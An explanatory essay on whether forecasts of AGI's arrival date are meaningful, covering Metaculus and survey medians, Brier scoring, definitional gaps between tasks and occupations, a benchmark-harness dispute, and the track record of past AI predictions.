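# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive: whether it is meaningful, and whether it makes arrival seem inevitable

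## What a forecast of AGI's arrival date is, and the two complaints against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups publish estimates of when someone will first build one, and those estimates reach newspapers, investors and governments. Definitions of AGI vary, so each estimate has to come with a definition.

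One current estimate comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. About 1,900 of its users have forecast when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In October 2026 their combined forecast was 8 November 2030, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036.

The precision of the day is misleading. Together, the users have produced a probability distribution over when AGI might arrive, and 8 November 2030 is the median date, meaning the crowd thinks AGI is as likely to come after it as before it. Metaculus usually brackets the middle half of a distribution. If it does so here, the crowd also gives a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives before the end of March 2028 and a one-in-four chance that it arrives after October 2036 or never.

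The range is lopsided, extending less than three years before the median and almost six years after it. This matters when people compare forecasts by a single number, because a long tail of late dates pulls the mean well past the median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus question and its criteria, has shown an expected date in 2036. That date is a mean, so some of the gap between 2030 and 2036 may come from comparing a median with a mean.

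The distribution also changes over time. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, put the question to Metaculus users in January 2020, and by the end of October 2025 their median was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Over the following year, the median moved about two and a half years earlier. The early end of the range shifted by only about six months, while the late end moved more than eight years earlier. So the crowd mostly lost confidence in late dates, which the median alone would not show.

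Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) examines the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo is forecasting when there will be an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval (from the 10% point to the 90% point) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. He objects to summarizing it as "four years" because nearly everybody would take that to mean "between three and five". Ord's own median is 2038, and the median of the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters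 Update Their AI Timelines* is 2050, though each forecast is of a different event.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within about three years. Many readers took the title for a prediction. According to their group's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026), 2027 was a most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers compared 2027 with a newer median and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to the end of 2030, but the comparison exaggerated the change.

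### How to score a probability

A forecast of this kind is not proved false if its median date passes without AGI. The quality to look for in a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen.

The usual way to mark a single forecast is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

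where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Take two forecasters, one who says 90% and one who says 60%:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
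| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The bolder forecaster wins if the event happens and loses heavily if it doesn't. Neither outcome tells us who had the better judgement, because one event is compatible with both probabilities. For that we need many questions. If an event of this type really happens with frequency $q$, the average score works out as

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q).$$

The first term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the true one, and the second is luck that no forecaster can remove. Suppose the two people repeat their forecasts of 90% and 60% on ten similar questions, and seven of the events happen. The average score is 0.25 for the 90% forecaster, the same as for somebody who says 50% throughout, and 0.22 for the 60% forecaster. If nine happen, the averages are 0.09 and 0.18, so the 90% forecaster does better. The two would score equally if 75% of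 the events happened, which is halfway between their forecasts.

Applying this to AGI means turning the distribution into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will exist by the end of 2028. If the year ends without it, Kokotajlo's 27% scores about 0.07, which is respectable, though critics would probably call the forecast a miss. If AGI exists by then, he scores about 0.53. One could write a similar question for every year up to 2100 and collect dozens of scores, but they would not amount to a track record, because they would all depend on when a single event happens.

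### The two complaints

The first complaint is that nobody can know the date. Forecasters already accept a mild form of this. Ord opens his essay by saying that no one knows when AI will transform the world and that the evidence is too weak to settle the date. He proposes planning with the whole probability distribution over dates. A mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year should start preparing, even without knowing the date of the eruption.

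The volcano comparison does not answer a harder form of the complaint. AGI forecasters have no past arrivals to check their percentages against, the way volcanologists can check theirs against past eruptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and then checked by researchers, makes this point and adds that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on when AGI will arrive. Its table of signals rates specific timeline predictions "Low" because they have no track record and their outputs swing with the assumptions. It rates the general shift towards earlier dates "High", but the ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, and the report says they do not measure predictive accuracy. On this view, the problem with "27%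 by 2028" is the probability itself, and a broader distribution would not fix it.

The other complaint is that forecasts make AGI's arrival seem inevitable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI "adds a veneer of inevitability to conversations about AI". In its view, people come to believe that if one company fails to build AGI, another will. This belief gives governments an excuse to leave today's AI systems alone while they wait for AGI, and it gives companies a sales pitch for investors. The institute says that people who warn of catastrophe also spread the belief, because they too describe an enormously powerful machine that will arrive soon.

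So far, no measurement supports this charge against date forecasts in particular. AI Now supports it with executives' statements and episodes in policy, and criticizes AGI talk in general, including claims that AGI is months or weeks away. Whether a probability distribution that runs past 2050 affects readers the same way as an executive's slogan remains to be tested.

Critics often make both complaints together. AI Now itself cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is evidence about whether early dates are right, not about whether hearing them makes people fatalistic. An excellent forecast that was never published would convince nobody, and a date picked at random could convince millions if enough front pages carried it. The two complaints also have different remedies,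 which can conflict. Better evidence for a date answers the complaint about knowledge but may aggravate the complaint about belief, since it gives people more reason to trust the date.

### What "inevitable" can mean

Some of the quarrel is about a word. People call AGI inevitable when they mean one of three quite different things.

Forecasters may mean that AGI is likely if present trends continue. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment, scaling and improvement will continue. They then list what could break that assumption: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, and two things people would do deliberately, public backlash and regulation.

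Or they may mean that AGI is certain to come eventually. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, writes in the same correction that AGI "will eventually be built", but says it cannot confidently predict a specific year. This belief still leaves room for choice. I can be sure that a friend will quit her job one day and still think she has a say in it.

The strongest meaning is that someone will build AGI whatever governments, companies or the public choose. Only this is a claim of inevitability, and it is the claim AI Now objects to. The remark about one company replacing another is weaker. If it is true, no single company can prevent AGI by abstaining, but a law or treaty that binds all of them still might.

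A date forecast does not commit its author to the inevitability claim, and a small example shows why. Suppose a forecaster thinks it a coin-flip whether governments will impose a strict limit on AI development. She gives AGI by 2030 a 90% chance without the limit and a 10% chance with it. Her overall probability is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$

so her median date is 2030. A second forecaster who thinks that limits make no difference, and says 50% either way, also has a median of 2030. The two publish the same year and disagree completely about whether a legislature can affect it.

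Some forecasters now state which of these quantities they are giving. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for a government slowdown, and that some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. Its forecasts have since been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. In the example, this would mean publishing the 90% and leaving others to judge the chance of a limit. Such a forecast is reasonable and far from claiming that AGI is inevitable, but a journalist who drops the condition will make it sound like that claim.

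### Four tests of a meaningful forecast

A date forecast can't be scored unless the event is defined. The Metaculus criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the machine and try to expose it. A system might pass that test without meeting Kokotajlo's threshold, which is matching top human experts at most things. Ord defends a looser standard with a comparison to hikers who climb into a cloud: they can't name the step at which they entered it, but they were right to pack ropes for it. He grants that the concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and he thinks this is already happening.

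The forecast should also be more informative than a guess. For a yes-or-no question, an obvious benchmark is always answering 50%. No AGI forecasts have been resolved, so evidence that one beats a guess has to come from how earlier AI predictions fared and from the soundness of the method that produced the date.

A forecast should bear on a decision, but even a well-defined and well-founded one can leave everyone's plans unchanged. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

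The final test concerns the effects of publishing the forecast, including whether it is reflexive, meaning that its publication changes the chance or timing of AGI itself. This test matters even when a forecast fails the others, because a date with no defined event and no evidence behind it is uninformative but can still influence spending, laws and public expectations.

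## Defining the event being forecast

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has come closest to measuring how much the definition of the event matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

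### Tasks and occupations

The question about tasks concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerned full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also said "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither event requires any employer to buy the machines.

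The forecasts put full automation 69 years after HLMI. But on a plain reading, full automation can't come later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

Some of that gap comes from how flat the full automation curve is. At the early end the gap is only ten years, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The full automation curve then takes 79 years to climb from 10% to 50%. At that slope, a shift of five percentage points in people's beliefs moves the date by about ten years, so the 2116 date exaggerates how much the beliefs differ. They do still differ, since a straight line between the two known points puts full automation at about 15% in 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%.

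Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who expected a disruption had a reason to give later dates for full automation. The full automation question also came at the end of a series in which respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and they may have taken full automation to mean that employers actually replace their workers.

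Physical work looks like a weak explanation, given which jobs respondents said would be automated last. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences, healthcare, management and the arts, with no manual trade in the top five.

It is easy to confuse feasibility with adoption. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues say the full automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, which is the opposite of what the question says. A respondent halfway through a long questionnaire could make the same mistake.

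In the 2016 survey round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers expected HLMI in about 45 years and full automation in 122. Every round since has also shown a gap between the two forecasts.

The initials HLMI also refer to different events in different papers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used them for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Sarma and colleagues list another definition, in which machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Someone who compares "HLMI forecasts" from different papers may be comparing forecasts about every task, more than 90% of tasks, and most professions.

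### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also used two forms of the question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Both questions cover three points on the same curve, so a person with a settled view should give matching answers to either. But the half who supplied years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in about 2040, while the half who supplied probabilities reached it after 34 years, in about 2057. One plausible reason is anchoring, where people who see 40 years mentioned in a question take that as a sensible length of time to consider, but the survey did not test this.

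To get the headline date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaged the curves with equal weight for each version of the question, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. The result was 2047, some years from the date that either half of the respondents had given. A different weighting would have produced a different date, and the researchers say they do not know which version of the question gives more accurate answers.

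The researchers treat this sensitivity to wording as a weakness in their own results. If an apparently unimportant change in the question shifts the answers this much, they reason, even the average of many answers may be a poor guide to the truth. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Switching between asking for a year and asking for a probability made a bigger difference than that, and asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much bigger one.

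Framing effects distort comparisons over time less if the wording stays fixed. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### The latest forecasts

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces a later round of the survey, with answers from December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian financial newspaper, gives the dates. Respondents now give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later. About 10% of the people invited replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. The answers were also more than eighteen months old by the time they were published.

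The newest poll is much smaller. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and the Romanian technology site Playtech reports the answers in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts on HLMI, from Portfolio | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the whole survey) | 50% by 2042 |
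| AI Impacts on full automation, from Portfolio | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Same survey | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
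| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same event | People with strong records on short-range questions, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A system passes an easier set of tests than in the question below | About 1,800 users, July 2026 | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | A system passes tests that include a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a robotics task | About 1,900 users, October 2026 | Median November 2030 |
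| Cybernews, from Playtech | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | 22% say it exists; another 24% expect it within two years |

The medians in the table range from 2028 to 2098. The table doesn't establish that definitions explain the whole spread, because the groups not only forecast different events but also consisted of different people who answered at different times. Only AI Impacts gave different wordings to random subsets of the same population, so its 69-year gap is better evidence about the effect of wording than any comparison between rows from different organisations.

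The events also can't be ranked neatly by difficulty. A system that cost three times as much as a human worker and couldn't fold a shirt might meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it would fail the definition of HLMI on both counts. A system that was slightly better and cheaper than ordinary workers at everything might count as HLMI and still fall short of the 90th-percentile professional. The institute uses people's performance in 2025 as a fixed baseline, which is useful because the standard would otherwise keep rising as professionals improved by using AI.

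The panel is also forecasting an opinion. Panelists estimate the chance that more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, so their reluctance to agree could delay the event. A footnote to the institute's article describes the event differently again, as a system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

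Metaculus needs tests that someone can run and judge. Sarma and colleagues argue that this biases such platforms towards early dates, because a checkable question has to set a narrower target than the broad idea of AGI, and narrower targets are easier to reach. The two Metaculus questions fit that account. In late July 2026, the site's list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a gap of about four years between forecasts from the same community.

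The Cybernews percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 22% of respondents say that AGI exists, there may be no respondent who thinks the chance that it exists is 22%.

Some forecasters also date different stages of AGI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues separate the year a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the year businesses use it widely and the year it shows up in wages or productivity. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into gains across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, so the delay may be shorter for AI, but it need not be zero. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

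### What a median of 2050 leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 2050 is easy to misread as the year by which its experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is their median on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and they gave that assumption an 80% chance. To get the overall probability of AGI by some year $t$, multiply the two:

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before 2100}).$$

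The experts gave three points on the conditional curve.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The 20% missing at the bottom of the table covers AGI after 2100, no AGI, and AGI that most of the panel would not recognise as AGI.

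The overall median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. This requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation between those years puts the overall median in 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the date people quote.

The correction matters when the panel is compared with the AI Impacts survey. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues entered every answer of "never" as 100 million years, which kept those respondents in the distribution. If the newer round did the same, its 2042 should be compared with the panel's corrected date of 2057 or 2058, and the apparent disagreement between the two groups grows from eight years to about fifteen.

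Even this calculation is rough, because 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate questions, and the median expert on one need not be the median expert on the other. Take a panel of three. On whether AGI arrives before 2100, their answers are 50%, 80% and 95%. On whether it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, their answers are 30%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and multiplying them gives 40%. What the panel believes depends on who gave which answers:

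| | Panelist A | Panelist B | Panelist C | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pairing | 50% × 50% = 25% | 80% × 30% = 24% | 95% × 90% = 85.5% | 25% |
| Another pairing | 50% × 30% = 15% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 95% × 50% = 47.5% | 47.5% |

The published medians are the same in both cases, but the typical panelist's probability of AGI by 2050 is 25% in one and almost twice that in the other. The institute could resolve the ambiguity by multiplying each expert's two answers and taking the median of the products. "About 40% by 2050" is a reasonable estimate from the medians alone, but they don't justify precision to the nearest five percentage points.

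### Whether there is a threshold to date

Some critics think a better definition would not fix the problem, because the idea of an arrival is itself mistaken. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that there is no level of capability at which AI's effects on the world suddenly change. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), object that the term makes researchers seem to agree when they are pursuing different things.

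These objections are strong largely because AI systems have uneven abilities. A system may write code like an expert and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues describe a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, helped consultants do more and better work on tasks within its range but made their work substantially worse on tasks outside it. If abilities stay this uneven, no single quantity rises until it reaches "human level", and there is no agreed way to combine the separate abilities into one measure.

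One framework that Sarma and colleagues describe splits human cognition into ten domains, adapts psychological tests to each, and produces an overall score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. The tests also show severe deficits in basic abilities such as long-term memory. A system could gain many more points while its memory stayed as bad as before, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 is more than halfway to artificial general intelligence.

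Sarma and colleagues reply that uneven abilities do not make the concept incoherent. If AGI means doing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert, a system either meets that standard or does not. They concede that progress towards it is hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

The reply works, but it has a price: AGI's date becomes the date of the last task to fall. Suppose that human work consists of ten domains and that each one, independently, has a 90% chance of falling to machines by 2040. The chance that all ten fall by then is

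$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If the definition lets the system miss one domain, the chance becomes

$$0.9^{10} + 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.74.$$

Changing "all ten" to "at least nine" more than doubles the probability here, even though nobody has changed their mind about the technology. The difference is smaller for real domains because they are not independent, and an advance in one often helps in others. Even so, definitions that require "every" and "90%" can produce very different dates from the same beliefs. The strict version is also harder to forecast, because rapid progress on nine domains may reveal little about the tenth.

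The reply does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a threshold can be well defined and still not matter much. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that dangerous abilities, in cyberattacks or biology for example, may come before AGI under any definition. They recommend that forecasters state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities separately. This allows forecasting to continue, but it loses much of what people want from a single date.

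### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

How to define AGI became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era.

Much of the argument concerned a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The researcher François Chollet designed the original ARC-AGI to test reasoning on problems that a system could not have memorised. The third version consists of environments that people can solve every time, and when it appeared in March 2026 the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Six months later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

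The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information it has to work with. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed that Astra is AGI.

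Either score is far above 0.5%, but neither settles any forecast in the table above, because none of those forecasts is about ARC-AGI-3. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. For the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast to be met, its panel would have to agree that Astra outperforms strong professionals in every desk-based occupation. The harder Metaculus question still requires a Turing test and a robotics test.

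The Cybernews definition is looser, and respondents had to decide for themselves how wide "a wide range of intellectual tasks" is. A month after Astra's release, 23 of the 103 researchers said AGI already exists, while 4 said nobody can build it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, interprets the 23 answers as a sign that researchers still disagree about the definition and about how mature the technology is. That seems right, though the published answers don't show which systems those 23 people had in mind.

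Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI research may lack shared standards of evidence, in which case more data may not end disputes of this kind. The Astra scores support the narrower claim that a benchmark does not define an event until someone also fixes the test conditions. Suppose that in March a forecaster had defined AGI as a system that matches people on ARC-AGI-3, and given it a 10% chance of arriving by October. With a score of 99.9%, the event has arguably happened and the forecast looks poor, but with a score of 62.7%, it has not happened and the same forecast looks good.

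## Checking the record of past forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that before the century ended, people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later denied saying it.

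None of these machines arrived on time, but the misses differ. Simon attached no probability to his date and was simply wrong. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not. If he meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, mildly worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. The third forecast may have been Darrach's alone.

Two other well-known forecasts come due soon. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 in a forecast he made in 2011. Kurzweil also made many shorter-range predictions in a 1999 book. Volunteers checked them for *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) and found them surprisingly good. Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate,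 which is a reason for caution when forecasters assess their own predictions.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the early researchers were not careless, and cite the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. Its organisers thought that ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. They were among the few people with direct experience of what computers could do, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. Anyone choosing a forecaster in 1955 would have chosen them. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that its optimism would fade. He was much closer to the truth, but no one could have known that in advance from his credentials.

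### Ninety-five predictions

Famous failures make a poor sample, because people remember them for having failed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% likelihood, or the median of a group. If someone had predicted a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged, which mixes forecasts of different events. He called some of these choices "somewhat arbitrary" in a blog post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012).

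The predicted dates for AI varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and the standard deviation was 26 years even without the few predictions that went past 2100. The time from each prediction to its predicted date varied less. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had put AI a similar range of years away.

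Repeatedly forecasting that AGI is twenty years away suggests that forecasters lack real information about when it will arrive, because informed forecasts should give shorter waits as it gets nearer. If forecasters in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all say "twenty years", they have named 1980, 2000 and 2020, and at most one of them can be right. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but late enough that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check.

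A constant wait is not proof of foolishness, though. Suppose AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, so that every twenty-year stretch is a coin-flip. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would say "even odds within twenty years" in 1950, in 1970 and in 1990, and would go on saying it until the machine turned up. The chance of reaching 2010 without AGI would be

$$0.5^3 = 0.125,$$

which is bad luck but hardly a refutation. The trouble with this forecaster is that sixty years of research have told her nothing about how close AGI is. If the people in the database were like her, they were giving a guess about a rate, and the particular year they named was worth very little.

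The dates in the sample probably run early, because someone who expects AGI in 150 years has little reason to publish a forecast. Sceptics in the first decades of computing also tended to say that AI was impossible, which gave the database no date to record. The comparison with failed predictions is weak too, partly because there were only fifteen failed predictions and partly because predictions of a very long wait have not had time to fail. Armstrong replied to the second point that no prediction in the database from before the 1990s gave a wait of more than fifty years.

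Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AGI will arrive just within their own lifetimes, in time to save them from dying. The writer Kevin Kelly coined the name in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, he had heard that the computer scientist Pattie Maes compared predicted dates for mind uploading with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy and found that they matched, but nobody kept the data.

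The law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts checked the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they predicted AI would take. If everyone placed AI at the end of their life, a 30-year-old would predict a wait about 30 years longer than a 60-year-old would, and the correlation would be close to −1, but it was −0.017. The law may still hold for mind uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly, but fear of death does not seem to explain the dates people give for AI.

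### The misread column

The most quotable result in the 2012 paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the result in 2014. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out the mistake in 2016, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

The published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each prediction had been reached, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33. These were exactly the paper's counts of "experts" and "non-experts", suggesting that the paper had used this column to separate them. But "expert authority" described a method. It covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who offered a model or an argument was counted as a "non-expert".

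So Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, but Marcus Hutter, known for his mathematical theory of general intelligence, did not. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups, which made the groups' similarity less surprising. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously misclassified, so the column tracked expertise to some degree, but not well enough to support the finding.

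Armstrong then reanalysed an edited version of the data, grouping the forecasters by occupation. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general intelligence rather than on AI as a whole.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
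| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the 10–25 year window, and about four times as likely as people outside all three professions. This doesn't make them better forecasters. People who expect AGI soon have a good reason to work on it, so the difference may come from who enters the field rather than what they learn there. Each group is also small.

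The data therefore no longer support the claim that expertise adds nothing to an AGI forecast, and they don't support the opposite claim either. The finding that dates are widely scattered still holds because it never depended on the column. Most of the clustering also holds, since Armstrong still found a preference for predicting arrival in 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else".

The paper's theoretical argument also holds up, and may be its most useful part. Armstrong and Sotala use psychologists' research to list conditions under which experts tend to judge well: the task repeats, feedback comes quickly, and the problem splits into parts that can be analysed objectively. Predicting when AGI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. AGI has never arrived before, and most forecasters will get no feedback during their careers.

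They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". People are fairly good at predicting the results of grind, meaning steady work and money, as with the decades of growth in computing power. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody knows how to predict a solution date for. Forecasts of the form "computers will match the brain by year X, so AI will arrive in year X" assume that AGI needs only grind, and the forecasters in the database often did not defend that assumption.

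### A median that keeps moving

Surveys avoid one weakness of the old database, because the researchers who answer did not volunteer a date to the public. The AI Impacts survey has now run four times with nearly the same question. These are its median dates for HLMI, as Portfolio gives them:

| Survey round | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
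| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Some accounts, including VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, give the 2022 median as 2060, which makes the next change in the median 13 years instead of 12.

The predicted wait fell by 27 years, to 18, over a period of eight years, which breaks the old pattern of AI staying twenty years away. A sceptic might notice that 18 years is within the range that forecasters in the database often chose. The next few rounds will show whether the prediction stays there.

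A moving median has two possible explanations. Take a researcher who gives AGI by 2050 a 50% chance today. If she expects to be saying 60% next year, whatever happens in between, she ought to say 60% now. For a consistent forecaster, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

$$p_{\text{today}} = E[p_{\text{later}}].$$

When a forecaster raises her probability, either she has learned something she could not have counted on, or she has corrected a misjudgment of the evidence she already had.

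If the respondents learned something new, the 2042 median already reflects what they know, and there is no reason to expect the next median to be earlier. If they are slowly correcting a habit of underestimating AI, the next median will probably be earlier, and readers have good reason to assume a date earlier than 2042 now.

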